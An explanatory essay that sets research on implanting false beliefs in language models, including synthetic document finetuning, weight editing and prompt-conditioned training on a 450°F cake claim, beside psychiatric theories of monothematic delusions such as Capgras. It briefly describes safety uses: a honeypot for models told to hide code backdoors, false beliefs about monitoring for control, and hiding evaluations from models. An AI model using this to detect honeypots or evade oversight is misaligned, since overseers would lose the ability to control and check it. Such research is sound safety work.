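# How isolated implanted falsehoods persist or spread in edited language models

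## What is an implanted falsehood, and how is one put into a language model?

An implanted falsehood is a false claim that researchers have deliberately made a language model assert. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. If a user asks how hot the oven should be for a cake, an ordinary model answers 350°F, the usual advice. Researchers can alter the same model so that it answers 450°F and defends the figure. They have used this claim since 2025, and it is a useful example because its consequences are easy to work out. If it were true, baking times would be shorter, kitchens would be hotter, fuel bills would be bigger, and ovens would wear out sooner.

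It is easy to make an edited model (a model into which someone has implanted a claim, by whatever method) give the wrong answer. It is harder to tell whether the claim has spread beyond that answer. The claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F may be isolated in the model, or the model may also use it unprompted when it writes recipes and calculates fuel use, as it would use the boiling point of water. An isolated claim would resemble a monothematic delusion, a single bizarre conviction in a person whose other beliefs are unremarkable. For example, a man may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife and still do his job and his taxes as before. Asking about the oven temperature can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because both answer 450°F.

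"Belief" is a loose term here. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) take believing a claim to mean behaving consistently with it across a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. The Alignment Forum essay *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can simply be checked. If that is right, whether a model believes an implanted claim may vary from one claim to the next, and even between two tests of the same claim.

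"Delusion" has a second meaning in machine learning. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, use it for mistakes that a model makes with unusual confidence, without anyone having implanted them. They estimate the model's confidence in each answer, for instance from the probabilities it gives to the words or from how often it repeats the answer over several tries. A wrong answer counts as a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers. This definition does not depend on whether the error is isolated from the rest of what the model knows.

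### Weights, training and prompts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of simple operations on numbers. Some of these numbers, called weights, stay the same from one run to the next. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion weights.

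Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in text, much of it from the web, and for each token the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Over trillions of tokens the weights come to reflect the regularities of the text, including the 350°F that a great many pages about cakes mention. Nobody typed that figure in, and nobody can correct it by opening a file and editing an entry. The text stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has no record of anything later.

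Finetuning is more training of this kind on a smaller body of text chosen for a purpose. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions; Meta labels such versions "Instruct". A prompt is the text that the model receives when someone uses it. It often includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's first message. A prompt affects the model's answers only while it is present and does not change the weights. Someone can introduce a falsehood through either finetuning or a prompt.

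### Why anyone would want a misinformed model

Most of this work comes from AI safety research. Some researchers train a model to misbehave in a specified way, often by giving it particular beliefs about itself or its situation, and then study how the misbehaviour arises or whether an auditor can find it. They call these models model organisms, after the flies and mice studied in biology.

Other researchers want to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with falsehoods. Wang and colleagues trained Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku on false accounts of how to make ricin, methamphetamine and petrol bombs, so that a user who tricked the model past its refusals would get useless instructions. In one published example, the model says to make a petrol bomb from orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves.

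Another experiment used a honeypot, a set-up that leads a misbehaving model to reveal itself. The implanted claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". A model instructed to hide a backdoor in its code then has a reason to write such a comment, which anyone can search for. A developer might likewise give an untrustworthy model false beliefs about lab security and monitoring to make it easier to control.

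A newer reason to implant a falsehood is that models often notice when they are being tested. Good behaviour from a model that has noticed the test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, mention that one way around this is to make the model believe it is not being evaluated.

Some of these uses need firmer beliefs than others. Wang and colleagues point out that it may be enough to make an untrustworthy model unsure how closely it is being watched. Replacing dangerous knowledge requires firmer beliefs, because users will challenge them. Wang and colleagues also advise caution outside the laboratory. When asked, current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods in training. Models that come to expect such tampering may also put less trust in what people tell them.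 If a company uses the technique on a widely deployed model, Wang and colleagues recommend that it tell the model so, even if it does not reveal the particular claims.

### Prompts and direct weight editing

The easiest way to implant a claim is to write it into the system prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each false claim, as convincing as it could make them. They kept the prompt that did best on a test where the model reads a true and a false account and reasons about which is more likely. This worked better than pasting a long description of the false world into the prompt, with or without 20 sample exchanges, eight of which showed an assistant asserting the falsehood.

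Direct weight editing changes the stored fact itself. Its best-known methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, treat certain weight matrices inside the model as a lookup table. The activations for a subject ("the capital of France"), which are intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text, act as a key, and the matrix returns a value that leads to the answer ("Paris"). The method calculates a change to the matrix so that the same key returns a value that leads to a different answer, such as "Rome". AlphaEdit adds the condition that the change should leave a large body of other facts undisturbed. In the cake example, the edit changes the completion of "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" from 350F to 450F.

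Weight editing suits a claim that fits into one short sentence. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories, so they broke each story into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite each claim as a subject with an old and a new object. The stories fit this format poorly. One concerns a 2022 vote in Kansas on an abortion amendment, and a bare edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" gives the model nothing to connect with the rest of the story. If the edit includes that context, the key no longer represents the subject alone, because the activations at the end of the subject also carry information from the text before it. The study's bad results for weight editing are therefore stronger evidence against using it to implant stories than against using it for the single swaps it was designed to make.

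### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, makes no attempt to find where a fact sits. It continues ordinary training with a doctored library. Wang and colleagues described the pipeline in April 2025, building on earlier safety experiments, and Slocum and colleagues refined it. In the refined version the cake claim goes in like this:

1. The researchers supply a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. A matching description of the real world (350°F, butter at room temperature) serves for the tests later on.
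2. A language model brainstorms the types of document in which such a claim might appear, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then thinks up specific documents of each type.
3. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises each one. The usual quantity is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim.
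4. The researchers put the same short marker, a tag reading DOCTAG, at the head of every document. They mask it, which means that the training program leaves the marker out when it adds up the penalty.
5. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, another 40,000, from a public collection called C4.
6. They finetune an Instruct model on the whole pile, with the same next-token penalty as in the original training, using an economical technique called LoRA.

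The universe context supplies details that a bare claim leaves out. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the year might change length, or something else might hold it steady. A longer description can settle such points, and it makes the claim easier to believe. It also makes later results harder to interpret, because an edited model that states a consequence of the claim may have inferred it or may have learned it from the documents.

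The marker and the web pages are meant to reduce a side effect of plain SDF, which is that the model brings up its new subject where it does not belong. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model given a false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio mentions the drug when advising on a career in healthcare policy. When every synthetic document opens with the marker, the model can learn to associate raising the subject with the marker, which no user types, and still absorb the content. Together, the two measures substantially reduce stray mentions without weakening the implanted claims much. However, they are designed to limit where a claim surfaces, so if an edited model fails to mention 450°F in some setting, the training recipe may be part of the reason.

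LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed for training. For a weight matrix *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, full training would adjust about 67 million numbers. LoRA freezes *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* with 64 columns and *A* with 64 rows, which together have about one million numbers. The model uses *W* + *BA* (up to a scaling constant) in place of *W*. The rank here is 64, the value Slocum and colleagues normally used. Even a rank of 1 gave strong results when they trained for ten passes over the documents instead of one.

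They also varied the number and content of the documents. Claims typically began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims kept benefiting from additional ones. Documents worked best when they were consistent with the universe context and stated the claim plainly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents produced a large improvement, but then found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context. With the bug fixed, revision helps modestly.

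In the standard recipe, the synthetic documents read like articles and textbook pages, and none is a conversation. When the finished chatbot tells a user to bake at 450°F, it is therefore repeating in conversation a claim it learned from other kinds of text. The method doesn't require a falsehood. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents that discuss the models' own Model Spec, the description of how they should behave.

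### Twenty-four claims, four classes

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the claims into plausibility classes by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Class | What stands against the claim | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training text | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | 5 |
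| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of the real event, but no basic knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | 5 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on a closer look | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | 5 |
| Egregious | Basic science, history or common knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |

The egregious class includes the cake claim, along with claims that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. A person might mistakenly use a hot oven for a cake, but arithmetic that varies by place is barely thinkable, and an average over the class can hide that difference. The researchers acknowledge that they sorted the claims by rule of thumb, and they checked plausibility in two other ways. They asked the unaltered model to rate each claim from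 1 to 10, but the ratings were a fairly weak guide to how well SDF would work. The probability that the unaltered model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted this better, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, meaning that it accounted for over half of the variation between claims.

For each claim, the study compared the unaltered model with a prompted version, a version edited with AlphaEdit, and a version trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). It measured *belief depth*, which covers how widely a model applies the claim, how well the claim withstands doubt and argument, and whether the claim produces activations similar to those for facts the model learned in its original training.

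For the tests of behaviour, another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, acts as judge. It reads a true description, a false description and the model's answer, and decides which description the answer fits. The score is the share of answers that match the falsehood, leaving out any the judge calls ambiguous. The judge's instructions vary by test. On practical tasks, it must call an answer ambiguous when in doubt, while on questions about consequences, an answer that never mentions the falsehood normally counts as matching the truth. It is therefore reasonably safe to compare two versions of the model on the same test, but less safe to compare scores across tests. Scores for events after the cutoff need extra care. The researchers picked surprising true events, so the false version was often the better guess, and even the unaltered model's answers tend to match it.

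### One model for any claim

SDF needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a single model once to believe whatever appears inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas, divided evenly among the same four plausibility classes. For each claim used in training, language models wrote a universe context and up to 500 documents. Each training example begins with the claim in its tag, which is excluded from the penalty, and continues with a document written as if the claim were true. In one example, the tag contains the claim that a space probe has found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone, and the document is a post saying goodbye to the storm. Some examples contain true claims, so that the model does not learn to treat the tag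 as a sign of falsehood. Others pair the original model's answers with ordinary requests that have no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one, which teaches the model to ignore the tag when it is irrelevant. To test the result, the researchers put a claim in the tag that the model was not trained on.

Their main measure, the belief rate, counts an answer only if it acts on the claim and never names the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning the model writes before answering. "According to the provided facts, cakes bake at 450°F" would fail. In a further stage, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and rewarded the model for answers that met this standard. They acknowledge that a model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before.

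The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For comparison, the researchers trained 25 ordinary SDF models on one claim each. On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 to the rate. The original model's rate was low partly because answers that said where the claim came from did not count as belief. In a smaller run with 80 unseen claims, the original model went along with the tag in 30 per cent of its answers, but it did so without saying where the claim came from in only 8 per cent.

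The 0.86 rate is for claims from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000, still below 0.86. Model size may be the bigger obstacle. When Sutradhar and Roger gave the same training to Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, it acted on the claim in the tag about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

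## Why does a person come to hold one bizarre belief, and why does it stay?

Delusions are called monothematic if they concern a single theme and polythematic if they cover several unrelated ones. *Delusional Belief* (Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, 2011) illustrates polythematic delusions with the case of John Nash, a mathematician diagnosed with schizophrenia, who said that he would become Emperor of Antarctica and that he was the left foot of God on Earth. The paper concentrates on monothematic delusions because a single belief is easier to explain than a wide-ranging system of beliefs.

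The man who insists that an impostor has replaced his wife has the Capgras delusion, which researchers have studied more than any other delusion. People with this delusion agree that the supposed impostor looks just like the missing person, often a husband or wife. People with the Cotard delusion say that they are dead. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) describes a young woman who accepted that dead people do not usually move and talk, and that she did both, but still believed she was dead. In mirrored-self misidentification, people take their own reflection for a stranger.

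Bizarre beliefs can follow a stroke or head injury, and they also occur in dementia and schizophrenia. Researchers in cognitive neuropsychiatry try to explain them by working out which of a patient's mental processes have failed and which still work. They study one symptom at a time because two people with the same diagnosis may have different symptoms.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines a delusion partly as a false belief that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. Both parts of that definition have exceptions. A man with a delusion of jealousy may have a wife who really is unfaithful, and many patients waver in their conviction. Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs at all, partly because some patients do not act on them. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay treat them as beliefs and ask two questions about them, what brought the idea to mind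 and why the person accepted it when it is so implausible and so much evidence counts against it. They argue that each question needs its own answer, which gives the two-factor theory its name.

### What brings the idea to mind

For Capgras, the answer starts with how people recognise faces. In the psychologist Russell Bauer's model, the brain processes a familiar face along two routes, one that identifies the person and one that produces an emotional and bodily response. People with prosopagnosia cannot say whose face they are looking at, but some still show a bodily response to faces they know. As *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* recounts, Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that Capgras is the reverse. The patient can tell that the woman looks exactly like his wife, but he lacks the usual response to her.

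Researchers can test this with the skin conductance response, a brief change in how well the skin conducts electricity. It reflects activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating. In most people, familiar faces produce a larger response than unfamiliar ones. Ellis and colleagues reported in 1997 that five patients with Capgras did not show this difference, while healthy people and psychiatric patients with delusions unrelated to identity did.

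The five patients could name every famous face in the experiment, so they could still recognise faces. Their autonomic responses to other things were normal, so that system was working too. Ellis and colleagues therefore placed the fault in the connection between face recognition and the autonomic system. A later study by Brighetti and colleagues found the same flat response to photographs of the patients' own relatives. This finding is more relevant to the delusion, because nobody in these studies believed that an impostor had replaced a famous person.

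It is less clear why the delusion usually concerns only one or two people. If the connection has failed, patients should also respond too little to acquaintances. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay suggest that only a large gap between the expected and the actual response prompts the idea of an impostor. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* offers some support, citing findings that healthy people respond more strongly to the faces of loved ones than to other well-known faces. It also warns against assuming that a patient's difficulty is limited to loved ones because the delusion is. Finding out requires testing how well patients recognise other people.

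The step from a missing response to "that is not my wife" is an abductive inference, or inference to the best explanation. In the form described by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Even a bizarre hypothesis can fit this form, since a weak response to the woman's face is what one would expect if she were a stranger.

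The patient need not be aware of any of this. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010) point out in *Abductive inference and delusional belief* that people do not notice their autonomic nervous system working, so a man cannot feel surprised that his skin has failed to respond. On their account, the first thing he is aware of is the thought that this is not his wife. They therefore speak of "abnormal data" rather than abnormal experience.

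The same kind of explanation applies to other delusions. In Cotard delusion, people whose bodies hardly respond to anything might come to think they are dead. This account is speculative, and Coltheart, Langdon and McKay say it would be wrong if patients turned out to have normal skin responses. Two patients with the mirror delusion believed, for different reasons, that their reflection was someone else. FE had trouble processing faces, so the face in the mirror did not match his memory of his own. TH treated mirrors as windows. When someone held an object over his shoulder and asked him to touch it, he reached into or around the mirror. To TH, the man in the glass was standing in another room, so he had to be someone else.

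Some people with a paralysed left arm insist that they can move it. This condition fits less well because their damage did not suggest the idea. They have believed it all their lives, and it used to be true. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay propose that these patients lack the sensory feedback that would tell them the arm had not moved, so nothing prompts them to change their old belief. In Capgras, the damage instead gives patients a reason to adopt a new belief.

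### Why the person does not reject it

A person can lack the response to familiar faces that is missing in Capgras without having the delusion. In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995) studied four patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial frontal region, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. The patients recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces. In this respect they were like patients with Capgras, but they had no delusion.

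A great deal rests on this comparison, and the evidence for it is slim. The 1995 study was about face recognition. For the claim that such patients still know their husbands and wives, Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton cite a personal communication from Tranel in 2008. Their case is stronger because the same pattern turns up elsewhere. They list seven delusions for which someone has the same underlying problem and no delusion, including these five:

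| Delusion | Problem thought to suggest the idea | Who has the problem but not the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capgras: a stranger has replaced my wife | No extra bodily response to familiar faces | Patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
| Cotard: I am dead | Little bodily response to anything (a hypothesis) | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
| Mirrored-self misidentification: the person in the mirror is a stranger | Treating mirrors as windows, or trouble processing faces | Other patients with either problem |
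| Somatoparaphrenia: this arm is someone else's | A paralysed left arm | Many people with left-sided paralysis |
| Alien control: other people move my arm | No sense of having made the movement | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |

Two-factor theorists conclude that people with these delusions have a second problem, with evaluating beliefs. The first factor explains what the delusion is about, so it differs between delusions. The second explains why the person fails to reject the delusion, and the theorists take this factor to be the same in every case.

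*Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief* (Coltheart and Davies, 2021) gives a more specific account of the second factor, which they had for years described only in general terms. It uses an eight-step model, based on Peirce's work, of how an unexpected observation leads to a new belief. They argue that delusions involve a failure at the seventh step, where a person checks a hypothesis's predictions against the relevant evidence. For example, a husband with Capgras delusion believes that the woman he lives with is a stranger. A stranger should not know what the couple said to each other in private years ago, so he should give up the belief if the woman does know, but he keeps it.

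Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton argue that a person with a delusion has a weakened ability to evaluate beliefs but has not lost it. Odd ideas occur to everyone, so a person who had lost the ability should soon have dozens of delusions. Their best evidence comes from a patient known as AR. A stroke in the right half of her brain had paralysed AR's left arm, and she believed that the arm was her mother's. During a routine balance test, doctors ran ice water into her left ear. Afterwards she agreed that the arm was her own, but two hours later the delusion was back.

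Brain imaging shows that cold water in the left ear activates the right half of the brain, including parts of the frontal lobe. If AR had lost the ability to correct her belief, extra activity could not have restored it. But the water may have acted in some other way, such as by changing how the arm felt to her. It would then have removed the first factor for a while, and its effect would not be evidence about the second.

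A weakened ability to weigh evidence may still be enough to dismiss a passing thought, but the missing response to a wife's face recurs whenever the patient sees her. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay use the same idea to explain why some patients lose the delusion and then get it back. Family and doctors argue against the belief until the patient gives it up. When they stop arguing, the belief returns because the response is still missing. The idea would also explain how talking therapy can help someone whose delusion comes from brain damage, since a patient who weighs evidence poorly can still be persuaded by enough of it.

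### The calculation

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton express the theory in numbers using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. For two competing hypotheses, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

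Suppose that a man has a stroke on his way home and then sees his wife, but lacks his usual response to her. Before seeing her, he gives a probability of 1/100 that the woman is a stranger and 99/100 that she is his wife, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The missing response has a probability of 999/1000 if she is a stranger and 1/1000 if she is his wife, so the likelihood ratio is 999. The posterior odds are therefore 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of a stranger, which raises the probability that she is a stranger from 0.01 to 0.91. With these figures, the man has reasoned correctly, because the stranger hypothesis explains the evidence so much better that this outweighs its low prior probability.

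He then learns that his friends and family say she is his wife, that her ring is engraved with his wife's initials, and that she knows things about his past that only his wife could know. Elsewhere in the paper, Coltheart and colleagues give evidence of this kind a probability of 1/100 if she is a stranger and 90/100 if she is his wife. They do not calculate the new odds. Dividing the earlier odds of 10 to 1 by 90 gives about 0.11 to 1, so the probability that she is a stranger falls from 0.91 to 0.10. He should now believe that she is his wife. Even if he had been 99 per cent sure that she was a stranger, this evidence would bring him down to 52 per cent, and a second, independent set of equally strong evidence would bring him down to about 1 per cent.

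According to Coltheart and colleagues, patients with ventromedial damage go through this reversal, but patients with Capgras do not because they never accept the new evidence as something to be explained. They often explain it away, for example by describing small, nonexistent differences between the wife and the supposed stranger.

It can be reasonable to doubt evidence that conflicts with what one already believes. A man who is 99 per cent sure that the woman is a stranger should think it less than 2 per cent likely that he will meet this evidence against his belief. But once he has seen the ring and heard the same thing from several people he trusts, he has good reason to accept the evidence, however unlikely it seemed beforehand. According to Coltheart and colleagues, the irrationality lies in refusing it.

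### McKay's objections

McKay (2012), in *Delusional Inference*, accepts the two factors but thinks this account gets the second one wrong. His most serious objection is that if patients with Capgras cannot revise their beliefs in response to new evidence, they should not have adopted the delusion either, because the missing response was itself new evidence. The account works only if a patient loses the response, adopts the delusion, and then loses the ability to revise beliefs before anyone has had time to argue against the delusion. Such a patient would also be unable to learn that the government or the weather had changed, and McKay knows of no evidence that deluded patients are so rigid.

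McKay also questions the prior probability of 1/100. A man who saw his wife once a day and held that prior would expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries 0.00027 instead, or one impostor every ten years, which is still far too high for most people. With the likelihoods unchanged, the missing response now raises the probability of a stranger only to 0.21, so the man still believes she is his wife. Parrott's *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities* suggests that people with Capgras differ from others at about this point, because they regard more things as possible, given what they know.

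A third objection concerns the patients with ventromedial damage. Coltheart and colleagues have to assume that these patients also believed at first that their wives were strangers, and they acknowledge that they know of no evidence for this. McKay adds that the response is still missing when friends start to argue, and he asks why, if its absence was strong enough evidence to outweigh the wife's own word, it would not outweigh theirs. The illustrative figures partly support him. Together, the missing response and the counter-evidence are still about 11 times as probable if the woman is a stranger as if she is his wife. The man returns to the truth only because he initially found the idea of a stranger so improbable.

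In McKay's alternative, the second factor is a bias towards explanatory adequacy, which means that patients give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence and too little to its prior plausibility. McKay's model moves each prior probability part of the way towards an even split before applying Bayes' theorem. With two hypotheses and a bias of 0.02, each prior moves 2 per cent of the way to one half. The prior for the wife hypothesis barely changes, from 0.99973 to about 0.990, but the prior for the stranger hypothesis rises nearly fortyfold, from 0.00027 to about 0.010. This new stranger prior is almost the figure that McKay had called unrealistic, and with it the missing response again brings the probability of a stranger to 0.91.

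This removes the problem of timing, because the bias can come before the missing response, after it or along with it. Patients with ventromedial damage do not have the bias, so they never adopt the delusion. The model is less successful at explaining why the delusion stays. McKay does not apply it to the later counter-evidence, but the last column of this table does, using the same likelihoods as before:

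| Version | Probability of a stranger beforehand | After the missing response | After the counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coltheart and colleagues' figures | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| McKay's lower prior, no bias | 0.00027 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| McKay's lower prior, bias of 0.02 | 0.00027 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With these numbers, even the biased patient ends up believing that she is his wife. A patient who gives too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence should also favor the wife hypothesis, since it explains the ring and the friends' testimony very well. To explain why the delusion persists, McKay's account needs weaker counter-evidence, a stronger bias, or some further reason why the missing response outweighs all the other evidence.

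Some independent evidence suggests that people with delusions judge hastily. In a 1988 experiment by Huq and colleagues, participants saw beads drawn from one of two hidden jars and had to decide which jar they came from. One jar held 85 red beads and 15 yellow, and the other held the reverse. Deluded participants decided sooner than the others, nearly half of them after a single bead. McKay regards this result as broadly consistent with his view, but notes that it could reflect either the bias he proposes or sound reasoning. If the jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead already makes the mostly red jar 85 per cent probable.

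Coltheart and Davies's version of the second factor also avoids most of the timing problem. If the second fault lies only in testing a hypothesis against evidence that might refute it, a patient could still form a new hypothesis in response to a surprising observation, so it would not matter which fault came first.

### Is one factor enough?

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued from the 1970s onwards that there is no second factor, and that a delusion is what ordinary reasoning produces when a person tries to explain a very strange experience. He held that people who seem to have the same experience without the delusion have it in a weaker or briefer form. Maher cited an experiment by Torsten Nielsen in which healthy participants watched what they took to be their own hand making movements they had not made. Only two of the 28 guessed that the hand was not theirs. Others spoke of magnetism,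 hypnosis or an outside force. Maher reasoned that if a few minutes of this can lead healthy people to such ideas, months of something more intense could produce a lasting delusion. However, the participants were trying to explain a trick, and the experiment did not test whether their ideas would survive weeks of contrary evidence.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether patients with ventromedial damage have the same experience as patients with Capgras. Their skin responses are similar, but this measure is crude, and Maher's defenders can say that the underlying experiences differ. If Coltheart and colleagues are right that patients are not conscious of the missing response, there may be no experience to compare. A one-factor theorist would then have to find some other difference in the abnormal data.

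Current defenders of the one-factor view add that people respond differently to the same experience for ordinary reasons. Everyone is irrational at times, and people vary in what they find plausible, so the fact that only some become deluded does not prove that they have a disorder of reasoning. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, also warns that defining delusions by their poor relation to evidence risks assuming the two-factor theory from the start, because that definition suggests that poor reasoning separates delusions from other beliefs.

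People who believe that aliens have abducted them make a good test case. Richard McNally and Susan Clancy studied ten of them. All ten had woken up unable to move, with odd sensations and a feeling that other beings were in the room. These are symptoms of sleep paralysis, which is common and isn't caused by brain damage, and most people who have it do not conclude that aliens took them. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay reply that a second factor was still involved, which in these ten people may have been a prior readiness to accept New Age ideas such as astral projection. This reply leaves the two sides with much less to disagree about, because a taste for New Age ideas is an ordinary difference between people, and a one-factor theorist can accept that it matters. The two sides still disagree about whether patients with delusions such as Capgras also evaluate beliefs abnormally, and only tests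 of their reasoning on other subjects could show that.

### Prediction error

Another rival explanation traces both the strange experience and the strange belief to one faulty process, the brain's signalling of prediction errors. A prediction error is a mismatch between what the brain expected and what happened, and it normally prompts learning. According to *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (Corlett, Honey and Fletcher, 2016), delusions can arise when these signals occur at the wrong time or are too strong. Trivial events then seem important, and the person looks for an explanation.

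The main evidence comes from brain imaging. In a 2007 study, Corlett and colleagues taught people which foods caused allergic reactions in an imaginary patient, then showed them outcomes that matched or contradicted what they had learned. In healthy participants, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded much more to the unexpected outcomes. In patients with delusions, it responded about equally to both, and the smaller the difference, the more severe the delusions. Healthy people who had taken ketamine, a drug that can briefly cause delusion-like ideas, showed a similar pattern. Most of this work concerns psychosis, in which people often have several delusions along with hallucinations, so it does not show that the same process causes a single delusion after a stroke.

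Corlett and colleagues acknowledge that the early version of their theory did not explain why delusions last. If people form delusions because their beliefs change too easily, they should drop the delusions just as easily. In the updated theory, delusions last partly because going over them strengthens the memory. A delusion makes sense of a world that had become strange and frightening, so the person keeps returning to it, and being asked about it may strengthen the memory further. The person can also fit new evidence into the delusion. A man with Capgras who sees relatives hugging his wife may conclude that they are part of the plot. On this account, arguing with someone may fail to weaken the delusion or even strengthen it, whereas the two-factor theory predicts that enough good counter-evidence should weaken it, at least for a time. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay note that tactful questions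 lead some patients to doubt the delusion but make others suspicious or even violent.

Two-factor theorists have mostly tried to incorporate the prediction-error theory into their own. McKay suggests that overactive error signals could cause his bias, by making the missing response seem even more important than it is. He grants that either factor might then cause a delusion without the other, which brings him close to Corlett's position. But he still distinguishes perception from belief, because otherwise a person who saw an optical illusion and knew that it was one might count as deluded. Corlett and colleagues reply that the two theories describe different levels, and that perceptions and beliefs can differ in many ways and still depend on the same kind of process. Bortolotti and Miyazono also think that the two theories can be combined.

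In 2019 Corlett challenged two-factor theorists to find a patient with Capgras who evaluates beliefs badly but perceives faces normally. Such a patient would hardly help them, since the case would show that one fault was enough to cause the delusion. Nie (2019), in *Continuing commentary*, answers that the theory needs only people who have the abnormal response and no delusion, not the patient Corlett asked for.

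### Where the damage lies

If everyone with a monothematic delusion has the same second fault, they might all have brain damage in the same place. Coltheart reviewed case reports in 2007 and found that damage to the right frontal lobe was very common among patients with Capgras and other delusions. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton suggest that the crucial area is towards the outer side of that lobe. The patients with ventromedial damage fit this idea, since their damage was near the middle of both frontal lobes and spared the outer part of the right one.

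The evidence for the other delusions is less exact. One patient with Cotard delusion had bruising in the right half of the brain and some damage to both frontal lobes. FE and TH did badly on tests of right-hemisphere function, but those tests cannot identify which part of the hemisphere is impaired. In somatoparaphrenia, the damage that paralyses the left arm is in the right hemisphere whether or not the patient has the delusion. The theory predicts that the damage reaches the right prefrontal cortex only in deluded patients. Testing this would require directly comparing patients with and without the delusion.

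Corlett and the neurologist Ryan Darby object to the search for a single site, because complex abilities depend on networks that span many regions. Nie replies that the two-factor theory allows for this. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay had already described belief evaluation as depending on a circuit that includes the right prefrontal region, so damage elsewhere in the circuit could disrupt it. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a deluded patient whose right prefrontal cortex is intact no longer counts clearly against it. Nie also allows that a single injury might cause both faults, so counting lesions on a scan cannot decide how many factors a delusion needs.

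## When is a belief isolated from the rest of the mind?

Two-factor theorists try to explain why people with the Capgras delusion come to believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as a spouse, and why they keep believing it. They have less to say about what the believer should think and do next. If an impostor has replaced a man's wife, then his wife is missing, somebody arranged the swap, and the police should be told. People with the delusion often draw none of these conclusions. Coltheart and colleagues observe that they do not try to find out where the missing spouse has gone. Some do worry about the missing person, yet cooperate or even flirt with the supposed impostor.

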